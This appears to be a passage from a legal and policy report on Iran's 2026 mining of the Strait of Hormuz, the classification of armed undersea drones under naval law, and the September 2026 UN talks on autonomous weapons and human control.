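Iran's statements about the mining have changed. After its March denial, it acknowledged laying mines in international and Omani waters, i24NEWS reports. On 1 September its foreign ministry called American claims about the mining a pretext for new strikes, according to *US Claims of Iran Mining Hormuz Pretext for Resuming Strikes* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Two days later an Iranian military spokesman wrote that Iran had laid more mines on the southern routes the night before, according to Anadolu's *Iran claims new naval mines laid in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). This is both an admission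 and a boast, and a state that wants ships to stay away benefits from making such a claim even if it is false.

American forces began clearing the mines in April, and on 27 August their regional commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said they had cleared the established shipping lanes. President Trump had already said that no mines remained in the strait's "International Waters". The Joint Maritime Information Center, a multinational naval office that warns merchant ships, still reported a risk of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) says the operation took four and a half months. A month before the war, the last four American minesweepers based in Bahrain had left to be scrapped, according to Just Security.

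Who may clear the mines became a bargaining point. In late June, after a peace agreement that did not last, Iran's deputy foreign minister rejected a French offer to help and said that Iran alone would clear them, according to *Only Iran can demine Hormuz Strait under MoU with US* (2026), from the Iranian state channel Press TV. In August, Iran and Oman proposed a temporary corridor and a joint clearance project, according to *Oman, Iran propose temporary Hormuz corridor, mine-clearing* (Tridwip, 2026). Hague VIII does not give a minelayer the sole right to clear its mines during a war. Once the fighting ends, Article 5 gives Iran a stronger claim to that right in its own territorial sea than in Oman's.

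What the mines have hit is the least certain part of the record. IMO (2026) had confirmed 21 attacks on merchant ships by the spring, with 10 seafarers dead and about 20,000 stranded in the Gulf. IMO's *Statement on the peace agreement* (2026) reported at least 46 attacks by June. Both counts cover attacks of every kind, including missiles and drones, and neither gives a separate figure for mines.

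In September Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that the tanker *El Gaia* had struck a mine. US Central Command replied that an Iranian missile had disabled the ship the month before and that an Iranian drone had hit it again as it lay off Oman (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Rejects Iran's Mine Claim as Hormuz Shipping Threat Remains Severe*). By November the Guards were announcing mine strikes almost daily, but naval experts doubted the claims (Stickings and Watkins, 2026, *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*). The information center counted 17 tankers struck between 1 and 26 November but did not attribute the strikes to mines (Murray, 2026, *Strait of Hormuz*). In one of those weeks the Guards said mines had hit two tankers, while the British reporting center logged an "unknown projectile" in the same area.

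The claims then came faster. The Guards said that five tankers hit mines on 1 December (gCaptain, *Iran Says Tanker Catches Fire After Hitting Sea Mine*, 2026) and that three more had done so by 4 December (gCaptain, *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Say Three Oil Tankers Hit Naval Mines*, 2026). Maritime agencies generally report fewer incidents than the Guards and often describe them as projectile attacks.

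If the American account is right, Iran is doing openly what German planners did in secret in 1940. A missile strike on a neutral tanker is a deliberate attack on a civilian ship, but after a mine strike the minelayer can blame the ship's master. Iran's navy blamed the master of one of the burning tankers, saying the ship had entered a prohibited area with its identification system switched off.

Iran's position is roughly that it closed the waters, warned ships off and offered them another way through. The warnings probably give masters some of the notice that Article 3 requires, since they name routes to avoid. But they don't give the limits of any minefield, and a general statement that a route is contaminated covers too much water to be useful. The Guards have also published charts of corridors through Iranian-controlled waters, but these are weaker still as a safe alternative. They run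 under the Guards' surveillance, and Iran planned to charge $2 million a ship, according to Just Security. Making safe passage depend on a settlement also fails to meet a state's duty to neutral shipping. On 8 August Iran set five political conditions for reopening the strait, including an end to the American blockade of its ports and full compensation, according to Just Security's *Iran's Conditions for Reopening Hormuz* (2026).

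Iran never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *The Hormuz crisis* (2026) notes, or Hague VIII, but this gives it little legal defence. Its critics rely mostly on customary international law, as do critics of the United States, which has not ratified the law of the sea convention either. *The Strait of Hormuz as a Key Theater of War* (2026), from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that making a strait too dangerous to use breaks the law even if nobody declares it closed. INSS has an interest in the dispute, but the Nicaragua judgment supports much of its argument where the minelayer gives no proper warning.

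The strongest charge against Iran is that it mined Omani waters. The strait is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and Iran and Oman each claim a territorial sea of 12 miles, so there are no international waters at that point, although Trump said there were. If Iran laid mines on Oman's side, as it reportedly admitted, and Oman was neutral, it mined neutral waters, which no manual allows. The allegation that mines drifted is harder to judge, because a drifting mine may have been badly moored or never moored.

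The mines kept ships away from the strait, regardless of what they hit. Schuler reports that the strait averaged about 138 transits a day in 2025 and that traffic in mid-September was still about 90 per cent below the pre-war level.

### Which rules held, and why

The International Court of Justice said in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by pleading an exception. The same reasoning applies, with less force, when a government denies the facts.

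By that test, the duty to build mines that become harmless has held up well as a standard. Germany accepted it in 1915 while rejecting limits on where mines could be laid, and Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other of violating it when live mines are found adrift. Compliance has been less consistent, from the British mines of 1914 to the mines that broke loose off Odesa. The duty to clear mines has also held up, in that governments organised clearance after both world wars and after Vietnam. But the work took years and was never complete, and the winners made the losers do much of the dangerous part.

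Within weeks in 1914, governments broke the limits on area and published maps of their zones. They also broke the rule protecting trade. Britain and Germany justified this as reprisal, which under the court's test still showed some respect for the rule, but each side used the other's reprisals to excuse its own. By 1945 American planners felt no need to disguise the purpose of their mining.

Vague wording explains less about which rules states kept than lawyers tend to assume. The phrase "sole object" in Article 2 made the rule easy to evade, and states evaded it. But the promise to do their "utmost" to clear mines is just as vague, and states mostly kept it. The London Protocol was precise, yet it collapsed more completely than any mine rule.

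Technical cost affected when states could comply more than whether they wanted to. Mooring switches were cheap but unreliable in 1907, and dependable timers were available by the 1970s. The submarine rule had no technical solution, because no device could make room on a submarine for a freighter's crew.

Most of these cases are consistent with states following the rules that suited their military interests. A drifting mine threatens the fleet that laid it, so a navy loses nothing by making it sink. Clearing mines costs money and lives, but it is required only after the fighting ends, when the minelayer's own merchants want to use the sea again. Keeping mines out of the open sea and sparing trade would have defeated the purpose of most minelaying. Whether a state gives notice depends on why it lays the mines. Nixon wanted to close a port and announced his mines on television, whereas the *Königin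 Luise* laid mines to sink ships and gave no warning. Iran wants traffic to avoid some routes and use others, which may be why it advertises the danger but does not disclose the mines' positions.

Fear of reprisal did little to stop enemies from mining, because both sides wanted to use mines. Fear of offending neutral states restrained them rather more. Britain hesitated for months before mining Norwegian waters in 1940, and the United States gave Soviet ships three days to leave Haiphong. Iran has had less to lose by offending its neighbours, since they were already on the other side or, like Oman, had no navy able to stop it.

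## Is an armed undersea drone a mine, a torpedo or a warship?

No treaty deals specifically with armed undersea drones, so the rules for using one depend largely on which older category lawyers put it in. If a drone sent along a neighbour's coast in peacetime is a warship, it may cross the neighbour's territorial sea as long as it stays on the surface, shows its flag and does nothing hostile. If it is a mine, its presence there without consent breaches the neighbour's sovereignty. In wartime, a torpedo must become harmless after it misses, but a warship may turn round and attack again. States have mostly kept the naval rules that suited them, and a navy that can classify its own drone can choose which rules apply to it.

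### The drones that exist at the end of 2026

UNIDIR's *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025) identified 60 programmes in 17 countries to develop uncrewed surface and underwater craft. Few of the large underwater craft seem to be in service.

The US Navy wants Boeing's Orca drone partly to lay mines in secret. In July 2026 Congress's audit agency found that repeated setbacks had delayed the Orca by about five years, O'Connor reports. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing a drone called Manta Ray with Northrop Grumman, but expects it to take about a decade to become operational. In March Anduril announced that the Pentagon had chosen it to build another extra-large drone. In September 2025 Australia's government ordered a fleet of Anduril's Ghost Sharks for surveillance and strike, under a five-year contract worth A$1.7 billion.

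China showed two extra-large drones, the HSU100 and the AJX002, at a parade in Beijing the same month. Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that China has displayed drones for carrying torpedoes, special forces and supplies, but that outsiders cannot tell whether they work or are a bluff. Ukraine is the only state known to have attacked a warship with an underwater drone. In December 2025 it used one from the Sea Baby family against a Russian Kilo-class submarine.

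Two nuclear-armed designs are further from ordinary naval use. In July 2026 President Putin said that work on Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered drone, had reached its final stage. North Korea said in January 2024 that it had tested a drone that state media called Haeil-5-23. According to *Nuclear Torpedo Drones and Their Legality in War* (Pedrozo, 2023), the Haeil that North Korea paraded in 2023 is about 52 feet long, averages 4.6 knots and has a range of about 540 nautical miles, which would take it nearly five days to cover.

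### Can a ship with nobody aboard be a warship?

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries outward marks of its nationality. A commissioned officer must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew" under military discipline.

The law of the sea convention does not define a ship. Schmitt and Goddard, in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017), found that other treaties define it differently. A 1973 pollution treaty covers vessels of any type, including submersibles, while the international collision rules cover only craft that can be used for transport on water. Article 94 of the convention requires a ship to have a qualified master, officers and crew, which RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, treats as an obstacle for drones. Schmitt and Goddard thought it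 too early to say definitely whether drones are ships. *From technology to law*, a recent article on sea drones, concludes that they are, because no treaty definition of a ship expressly requires people on board.

A drone can easily meet the requirement that a warship carry marks, since a navy can paint them on. The dispute is over the requirements for a commanding officer and a crew. Schmitt and Goddard thought that treating remote control as command would stretch the meaning of the word, and that a craft with nobody aboard fails the crew test on its plain wording. They concluded that drones could not be warships as the law stood, though they allowed that the criteria might become less strict. *From technology to law* reaches a similar conclusion, but accepts that an officer ashore can command a drone that he or she steers or supervises. It holds that the crew must still be physically on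 board, and that a fully autonomous drone also fails the command test because software cannot hold an officer's commission.

The United States disagrees. Under the 2022 edition of its naval handbook, a drone can be a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew operates it "by remote or other means". The Chief of Naval Operations decides which drones get that status, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022). The 2025 edition of *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* covers even a vessel that operates independently of human decisions, and allows the officer and crew to be on another ship or ashore. This answers the point about software, because the commander is still a person.

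Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor who helped write the Newport Manual, argues from history that an uncrewed vessel can be a warship in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. The legal definition of a warship goes back to 1856, when states banned privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade. Privateers often hired criminals as crew, so he reads the definition as requiring military discipline, not people on board. Nasu and Letts add that the 1907 drafters cannot have meant to exclude uncrewed warships, because nobody had imagined one.

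That history explains why a crew must be under discipline, but it does not show that a ship can do without a crew. The American reading is also more convincing for a surface drone, whose operators can watch and steer it, than for one that is submerged and out of contact. The officer ashore commands the submerged drone only in the sense that he or she gave it orders before it left. A submarine captain may also be out of contact with headquarters, but the captain is aboard and can decide not to fire.

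Other states have said little. Australia's navy classes remote and autonomous craft as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Ukraine calls its drones weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has registered any as ships, according to *From technology to law*. Heintschel von Heinegg reports considerable opposition to warship status among the experts revising the San Remo Manual. Some members left that group and wrote the Newport Manual because they disliked the slow pace and the limits on changing the rules. The United Kingdom (2025) reported to the UN that a new series of revision meetings began in September 2025. So far the case for treating uncrewed craft as warships rests mainly on US Navy practice and the Newport Manual, which the US Naval War College published.

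### What warship status is worth

Ships, including warships, have a right of innocent passage through foreign territorial seas. They may also pass through international straits in their normal mode, which for an underwater craft may mean submerged. Weapons do not have these rights. Nasu and Letts think that naval powers could end up worse off by claiming passage rights for armed drones. Some coastal states already insist on advance notice from foreign warships, and more of them might resist passage by all warships if drones counted as warships. A coastal state might also treat any craft that can attack on its own as a threat to its security, even if it passes peacefully.

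Sparrow and Lucas suggest a compromise in which coastal states accept the passage of drones whose autonomous targeting is switched off. A coast guard would have trouble checking this, since there would be no crew to answer its questions or show it the controls. Sparrow and Lucas add that there is another reason for suspicion, because a navy will send an uncrewed craft where it would not risk a crew.

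In wartime only warships may attack, search merchant ships or enforce a blockade. Under the American handbook, a drone that fights must therefore either be a warship or act as an extension of the warship that launched it. Nasu and Letts conclude that a drone that is a ship but not a warship would be the least useful kind, because it could use force only in self-defence unless a warship launched it and kept enough control over it.

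A drone that counts as a weapon has no rights of its own, but Schmitt and Goddard point out that a navy may still use it wherever it could lawfully use a torpedo, missile or mine, because the right to attack belongs to the user. Denying drones warship status would therefore not keep them out of combat. It would mainly stop them from searching and capturing merchant ships, which they can hardly do anyway with nobody aboard to inspect the cargo.

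Warship status also affects how a state may respond if its drone is destroyed. According to *From technology to law*, an attack on a warship can be an armed attack that justifies self-defence, whereas destroying a weapon would not normally count as one. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks whether a state could claim self-defence over an uncrewed warship when nobody had died. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence, though that warship had a crew. If navies designated hundreds of cheap drones as warships, governments would have many more incidents they could treat as grounds for force.

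### The glider that China took in 2016

The best-known dispute over the status of an undersea drone concerned an unarmed one. In mid-December 2016 the American survey ship *Bowditch* was recovering two ocean gliders about 50 miles northwest of Subic Bay, in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. A Chinese warship took one out of the water in view of the American crew. The Pentagon said the glider had been measuring such things as salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound. China returned it after several days of argument.

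*China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea* (Kraska and Pedrozo, 2016) argued on the day the news broke that the seizure was unlawful. The Diplomat (2017) treated it as more of a legal grey area. The Pentagon called the captured glider a vessel, although the Navy's handbook of the time used the vaguer word "craft". Schmitt and Goddard read the change from "craft" to "vessel" as a step towards claiming ships' navigation rights for all such drones.

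The glider's legal category probably made no difference to the outcome. Nasu and Letts note that the *Bowditch* was recovering the glider and so had it under control. More importantly, the glider belonged to the US government, and states may not seize another government's property at sea in peacetime, whatever its category. Schmitt and Goddard also thought the American claim to immunity was sound, as long as the drone was used only for non-commercial purposes. Germany's naval manual takes a narrower view, under which a drone shares the immunity of the ship that controls it. That rule would have protected the glider beside the *Bowditch*, but perhaps not one that had been travelling alone for a month.

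Immunity does not protect a drone from an enemy in war. According to O'Connor, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in September 2026 to have captured two American underwater drones, a Dive-LD and a Remus 600, in the Strait of Hormuz. If the claim is true, Iran was entitled to keep them, because a belligerent may seize the enemy's military equipment as booty of war.

### When has a drone missed?

Article 1 of Hague VIII requires a torpedo to become harmless once it has missed, and San Remo rule 79 requires the same once it has completed its run. No treaty defines a torpedo. Nasu and Letts expect the answer to depend on the designer's intention, so a drone that a navy means to use once is likely to be a torpedo, and one that it means to recover is not. They also see an argument for a wider reading, because the rule exists to protect innocent ships and a recoverable drone can endanger them too.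 They do not say when a self-guided vehicle counts as having missed or finished its run.

The 1907 wording assumes that somebody aimed at a particular ship. A drone that patrols in search of any submarine of a certain type has no target until its software selects one, so it could spend weeks at sea without being able to miss. After it selects a target, there are at least four moments at which the duty to become harmless might begin:

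- **The first failed attack.** This fits the 1907 text best, and a drone could detect the event, since it would have passed its target without exploding. It suits drones that attack once.
- **Loss of contact with the target.** Sonar contacts fade and return all the time, so a drone that followed this rule strictly would often disarm itself for no good reason.
- **The end of its energy supply.** This works for an ordinary torpedo, which runs for minutes. A battery may last a large drone for months, and Poseidon's reactor would make the limit almost meaningless.
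- **A time or distance limit set before release.** Engineers could build this easily, and an inspector could check the setting, but neither Hague VIII nor the San Remo Manual gives a figure.

The rule is meant to keep stray weapons away from peaceful shipping, and only the first and last of these serve that purpose well. A navy could combine them by letting the drone search until a fixed date and disarming it earlier if an attack fails. It could still set an excessively long search unless states agreed on a maximum.

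*From technology to law* proposes a stricter rule, expressly as a suggestion for future law. A drone would neutralise itself within an hour after its operator lost control or oversight of it, and a fully autonomous drone would do so after losing contact with its headquarters. Drones on one-way attacks would neutralise themselves if they missed. This is a sensible adaptation of the 1907 limit for the surface drones that Ukraine steers by radio and satellite. Under water, however, it would disarm a drone about an hour after it dived. That would effectively ban long armed patrols, and supporters of the rule would need to defend that ban. Navies would probably reply that they lose control only when a drone leaves its assigned area or misses a scheduled report. That is close to the weak sense "control" must have for ordinary mines under San Remo rule 81.

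Rule 79 requires a torpedo to sink "or otherwise become harmless" after its run. A recoverable drone could comply by locking its warhead or torpedo tubes and sailing home, so the navy would not lose an expensive vehicle. Even if recoverable drones fall outside the torpedo rule, applying it to them would therefore place little burden on navies.

### A mine that moves

The San Remo Manual's definition of a mine covers explosive devices that someone has "laid" in the water or on the seabed. Nasu and Letts observe that the modern rules on mines depend more on how a navy uses a mine than on how it works, which makes the rules easier to extend. They are unsure whether the rules cover a vehicle that is itself the weapon. The American Submarine Launched Mobile Mine is an intermediate case, since it propels itself to a chosen spot and then waits there for a ship. Once it has settled, the rules on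 position and notice apply without difficulty.

A drone that keeps moving is harder to classify. Sparrow and Lucas raise the argument that armed underwater drones are sophisticated free-floating mines, which would put them under the one-hour limit. The comparison is only partly right, because a drifting mine goes wherever the current takes it, while a working drone follows a route and can turn back at a boundary. If the drone's motor or navigation fails while its warhead is live, that difference disappears, and the one-hour limit should apply from then on.

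Sparrow and Lucas also worry that merchant ships may avoid waters where such drones patrol, even if the danger is tiny. The law protects freedom of navigation so that ships will sail, so the fears of owners and crews matter as well as the actual danger. The experience of Hormuz in 2026 supports this concern, though the stationary CAPTOR mine caused no such alarm.

A notice about a drone can give an area and an end date but not a position, so it is useful only if the area is small. Sparrow and Lucas think the duty to record where mines lie makes little sense for a mine that moves. They argue that the purpose of the duty still applies, and that it requires a drone to be able to reliably make itself harmless on instruction or after a set period. A navy can also record what it knows at launch, such as the route, the boundaries and the time limit. The drone's own log would be a better record,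 but the navy can read it only if the drone reports or comes home.

Armed undersea drones could be easier to remove than ordinary mines, because a working drone can leave by itself. But someone has to find any drone that fails, and its last reported position may be weeks old. A minesweeping crew would then have to search the sea around that point, allowing for how far the drone might have travelled or drifted, whereas after an ordinary mining campaign it would start from a chart of where the mines were laid.

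### Three drones, three answers

If a drone lays mines, as the US Navy intends Orca to do, they count as mines once they leave the drone. The navy must give notice of them, record their positions and clear them, as if a submarine had laid them. The drone's own classification mainly affects its right to pass through foreign waters on the way. Recording the positions is the new difficulty, because if the drone sinks on the way home, the navy knows only where it planned to lay the mines, and errors in underwater navigation grow with distance. To meet its duty to record, the navy would need the drone to report the positions before it is lost, which means breaking its silence near an enemy coast.

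Schmitt and Goddard describe a more complicated version that American defence advisers proposed in 2016. A large drone would travel from shore and release smaller ones, which would wait, manoeuvre and attack ships that matched their targets. The large drone is the minelayer, and all the questions about mines that move apply to the small ones.

The second drone is itself the warhead. Russia and Ukraine both use remotely controlled, expendable boats full of explosives, which the Newport Manual classes as weapons, not warships. *From technology to law* fairly objects that Article 29 says nothing about whether a craft is expendable. The classification is still sensible, because a craft meant to explode at its target doesn't need a right of passage. If the drone goes straight to its target, it behaves as a torpedo, and the duty to become harmless after a miss suits it well. But the same drone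 could swim into a harbour approach, lie on the bottom for two weeks and attack the first frigate to leave. While it waits, it functions as a mine, but the torpedo rule would not require its user to give notice of it.

The label matters less for nuclear-armed drones. Pedrozo calls Haeil and Poseidon torpedoes, but argues that both are probably unlawful under rules that apply to any weapon. He assumes that they would explode off a coast to raise a radioactive wave against cities. He argues that deliberately using the sea as a weapon would breach the 1976 treaty against hostile environmental modification, to which Russia and North Korea are parties, and would fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Because his argument depends on that plan of attack, it would need reworking for a Poseidon aimed at a fleet in mid-ocean.

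The third drone fires torpedoes and comes back. Its torpedoes must become harmless after their run, but neither that rule nor the mine rules clearly apply to the drone itself, which doesn't explode and hasn't been laid. It looks most like a submarine, and it has the strongest case for being called a warship. But warships have duties that the drone could perform only if it were designed to, such as the London Protocol's duty to see a merchant ship's crew to safety. Nasu and Letts ask how it would determine whether a merchant ship had refused an order to stop. For armed extra-large drones, The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* suggests that crewed vessels may have to work alongside them, which would remove part of the reason for building them.

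If this drone is not a warship, it would face fewer rules than a weapon that can attack only once, even though it can attack several times. No naval rule would limit how long it may patrol armed, require anyone to announce it or make its owner collect it after the war. The general duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions would still apply, but the more specific protections for shipping would not.

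### Rules that follow function

One option is to classify an armed drone by what it is doing at a given time, not by what it is. This has a basis in existing law, because the rules for contact mines came to cover other types that navies used for the same purpose. Schmitt and Goddard say that drones must comply with the torpedo or mine rules to the extent that they share the relevant characteristics. *Unmanned Underwater Vehicles and the Normative Gaps of UNCLOS 1982* (Puspitawati, Susanto and colleagues, 2026) also favours a functional reading of the law of the sea convention.

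| What the drone is doing | Rules to borrow | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling with its weapons locked | Navigation and collision rules for ships | Coastal states need some way to check the lock |
| Waiting or patrolling armed | Mine rules on notice, records and safe routes | Notices and records give an area and an end date |
| Attacking | General rules on attacks, then the torpedo rule after a miss | States agree when a drone has missed |
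| Broken down or past its time limit | The one-hour limit for drifting mines and the duty to clear them | The drone disarms without an order from shore |

This would close the gap for the drone that fires torpedoes and returns, and it would stop a navy from avoiding the mine rules by adding a propeller to a mine. It also fits how states are supposed to examine new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review a weapon's legality before they adopt it. Schmitt and Goddard stress that reviewers must test the sensors, the weapon and the decision software together, in the waters where the navy expects to use them. A drone still needs this review even if its torpedo and sonar each passed years ago for use on a submarine.

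A legal test based on the drone's settings works less well for passage through foreign waters. A coastal state sees a submerged contact, or at best a hull on the surface, and cannot tell whether the drone is set to travel or to search for targets. A public status that the owner declares in advance, with a flag and an officer who answers the radio, is more useful there. Arms reporting needs fixed categories too. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states report weapons they have bought and sold, counts warships mainly by size, with a threshold of 500 tonnes for most. Many armed drones are far smaller, and UNIDIR lists the difficulty of reporting them among the register's limitations.

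The law probably needs to consider both an armed drone's function, to decide how a navy may use it, and its declared status, to decide where it may go. A state could switch between the two to its own advantage, sending a drone through a strait as a warship and then calling it a weapon when asked why nobody rescued the crew of the ship it sank. Requiring the state to declare the drone's status before launch and keep that status until the drone returns would make this harder.

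## Human control in the autonomous weapons talks and in national policy

Rules borrowed from mine and torpedo law would settle when an armed undersea drone must disarm and whom its owner must warn, but not how much a person must decide before the drone attacks. Governments have debated that question in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 parties to which states add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Naval mines have hardly come up, although they were attacking ships that no person had selected long before anyone spoke of autonomous weapons.

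### How naval mines fell between the forums

The CCW has had a protocol on mines since 1980, and states tightened it in 1996. It covers mines on land, including those laid to block beaches and river crossings, but its first article excludes anti-ship mines at sea and in inland waterways. Land mines are therefore subject to numerical limits on failure that no treaty sets for naval mines. When an army scatters anti-personnel mines by aircraft or artillery, the 1996 text allows no more than one in ten to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days.

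Sweden tried to close the gap by circulating a draft protocol on naval mines at the United Nations around 1990, and it raised the idea again before the CCW's first review conference in 1995 and 1996. Few governments took it up, and the conference focused on land mines and a new protocol against blinding lasers.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, also excludes mines, both in the original 2012 version and in the January 2023 rewrite. For the weapons it covers, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before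 development and again before fielding.

Hammerhead, the moored torpedo launcher that the US Navy is buying as a mine, is therefore presumably exempt from this review, while an undersea drone that patrolled with the same torpedo and sensors would have to go through it. The exclusion is easy to defend for a mine that sits still and explodes under whatever passes over it, but much harder for a weapon that classifies a submarine by its sound and sends a torpedo after it.

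### The definition of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks. This allowed the group to agree on content without agreeing on whether the result would be binding. Under its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, the group adopted its report on Friday, 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday because In den Bosch had stopped the clock to let the talks run late.

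The previous December's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening to carry out those tasks. The September text changed "can" to "is capable of". Just before the group adopted the paragraph, In den Bosch explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its primary function. Some delegations had proposed definitions based on purpose, which the group had not adopted.

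The definition does not cover every use of a capable weapon. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the outcome, a system falls outside it when the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the specific target and the timing. The exception also covers a specific group of targets, so its scope depends largely on how wide a "group" may be. In den Bosch is recorded as answering that the attackers must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they give the weapon a category of targets and it selects which objects in that category to attack, it remains an autonomous weapon.

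Three days earlier, Norway's delegate had explained that an enemy vehicle with a known number plate is a specific target and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, but that being an enemy vehicle is not enough to make something a specific target. At sea, the frigate now leaving a certain harbour would qualify for the exception, but "any submarine of the Kilo class" would not.

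The chair's statement has no legal force of its own, but no delegation challenged it when he invited comments. If the elements ever become a treaty, lawyers will cite the statement as evidence of what the drafters meant.

### Does a naval mine fit?

China came closest to raising the question in the public debate on 1 September, without naming mines. Delegates were considering whether the exception should apply only if people had also fixed the "moment of engagement". According to a United Nations transcript, China's delegate objected that passively activated weapons have existed since the First World War, that their users cannot know that moment in advance, and that a test based on it would cover many weapons China considers non-autonomous. Israel also wanted the phrase deleted, because it saw the choice of target as the critical judgement. Britain preferred to refer to the circumstances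 of the engagement. The United States preferred to refer to the timing of the attack, and its version seems to have survived.

Even if China's objection had succeeded, the exception would not have covered most mines. A minelayer does not know when a mine will explode or which ship will set it off. The exception could cover a mine only if the mine's target profile counted as a specific group of targets, and under the chair's reading it does not.

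How well mines meet the rest of the definition depends on the mine. A contact mine explodes when a hull bends one of its horns, which no one would normally call identifying or selecting a target. The Red Cross, whose own definition has no separate identification step, has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, but the CCW wording gives a navy good grounds to disagree. A modern influence mine is harder to exclude, because it matches a ship's signals to a target profile, which is a crude kind of identification, and then selects and engages the ship with no operator involved. An encapsulated torpedo such as CAPTOR clearly meets the definition.

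Because the definition starts from what a weapon can do, it also covers weapons with a person nearby. A controlled minefield that its crew can switch to automatic firing always has the capability to attack autonomously, so it falls outside the definition only while the crew is choosing each ship to attack. A homing torpedo falls outside when a submarine fires it at a ship the crew has tracked, but inside when the crew sends it into an anchorage to find a target.

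Navies that want their mines excluded can still argue that the group's mandate concerns "emerging technologies", whereas ship counters are decades old. The December draft also left open the possibility of excluding certain types of system, and according to Türkiye's closing statement, the September text left the definition open to later change. The CCW's own mine protocol offers a precedent for excluding anti-ship mines. But states would have to write that exclusion into the text, because nothing in the framework convention limits its scope to land.

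### "Control and human judgement"

For years the central phrase in the talks was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September the chair reversed it to "control and human judgement" because several delegations thought putting "human" directly before "control" was unclear.

Explaining its view of the change, the American delegation said that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that engineers had for decades built automated control measures into weapons to carry out judgements people had already made. Under this interpretation, the timer that shuts a mine down is a form of control, as is the depth setting that kept CAPTOR's torpedo away from freighters, and a boundary programmed into an undersea drone would be too. This is close to the weak sense that "control" probably has in the San Remo Manual.

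Türkiye went furthest in arguing that human control need not be constant. It asked the group to restore an earlier draft's statement that the text does not imply constant direct human control. On 4 September it put on record that nobody should read the text as requiring such control at every phase of a weapon's use. Like the United States, it also denied that customary law requires human control. Campaigners disagree with both governments about most things, but they agree that nobody has to be watching all the time. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that lobbies for a treaty, told the same session that the drafts did not mean constant direct control, and it welcomed the chair's proposal. Its condition was that people exercise the control and limit the weapon enough to make that control real.

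No one in that exchange would therefore rule out a drone merely because it is out of contact under water. They disagree over what must happen before launch. In den Bosch had drafted a sentence that permitted indirect control if humans had determined that the use would comply with the law. The United States objected to that condition. It accepted that commanders must make good-faith judgements on the information they have, but did not think that existing law requires a specific determination of compliance, or that one is always practically possible. The two positions would rarely produce different results for an attack within minutes of release. They could for an attack that may come weeks later, since a commander can honestly judge that a patrol plan is lawful without being able to say that each attack under it will be.

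Russia's position is looser still. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at the conference's preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate called human control important to complying with the law but said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. He saw no convincing case for new limits. Japan said in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement, and British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. None of these policies specifies how long a weapon may operate on its own.

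### The measures beside mine law

The elements also list measures through which states exercise control and judgement. The table compares each main measure with the nearest rule for naval mines.

| CCW measure | Nearest rule for naval mines |
|---|---|
| A responsible human chain of command | San Remo rule 46 puts the duty of precaution on everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack |
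| Limits on the types of target | None, apart from the general duty of distinction |
| Limits on duration | One hour for drifting mines; only a promise of effort for anchored ones |
| Limits on geographical area | No mining of neutral waters; safe routes for neutral shipping; no areas of indefinite extent, under the American handbook |
| A limit on the number of engagements (in the December draft, later deleted) | None |
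| Deactivation or neutralization, where feasible | Article 1 of Hague VIII and San Remo rule 81 |
| No material change to mission parameters without human approval | None |
| Testing, training and safeguards against bias | None specific to mines; Article 36 legal reviews, for states bound by them |

The autonomous weapons talks come closest to mine and torpedo law on deactivation, where the older rule is stricter. Hague VIII's one-hour limit for drifting mines applies whether or not a navy finds it feasible. The December draft let states either keep the ability to deactivate a weapon in good time or build it to destroy or neutralize itself. A timer would satisfy the second option without a radio link, which matters a great deal under water. But the draft's elements do not tie deactivation to any event, such as a broken mooring or a missed target, so each navy may choose its own.

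The limits on duration and area have a similar weakness. States should limit both appropriately, but neither limit has a figure. Türkiye reads the whole list as examples, and the chair's use of "inter alia" (among other things) to introduce it supports that reading.

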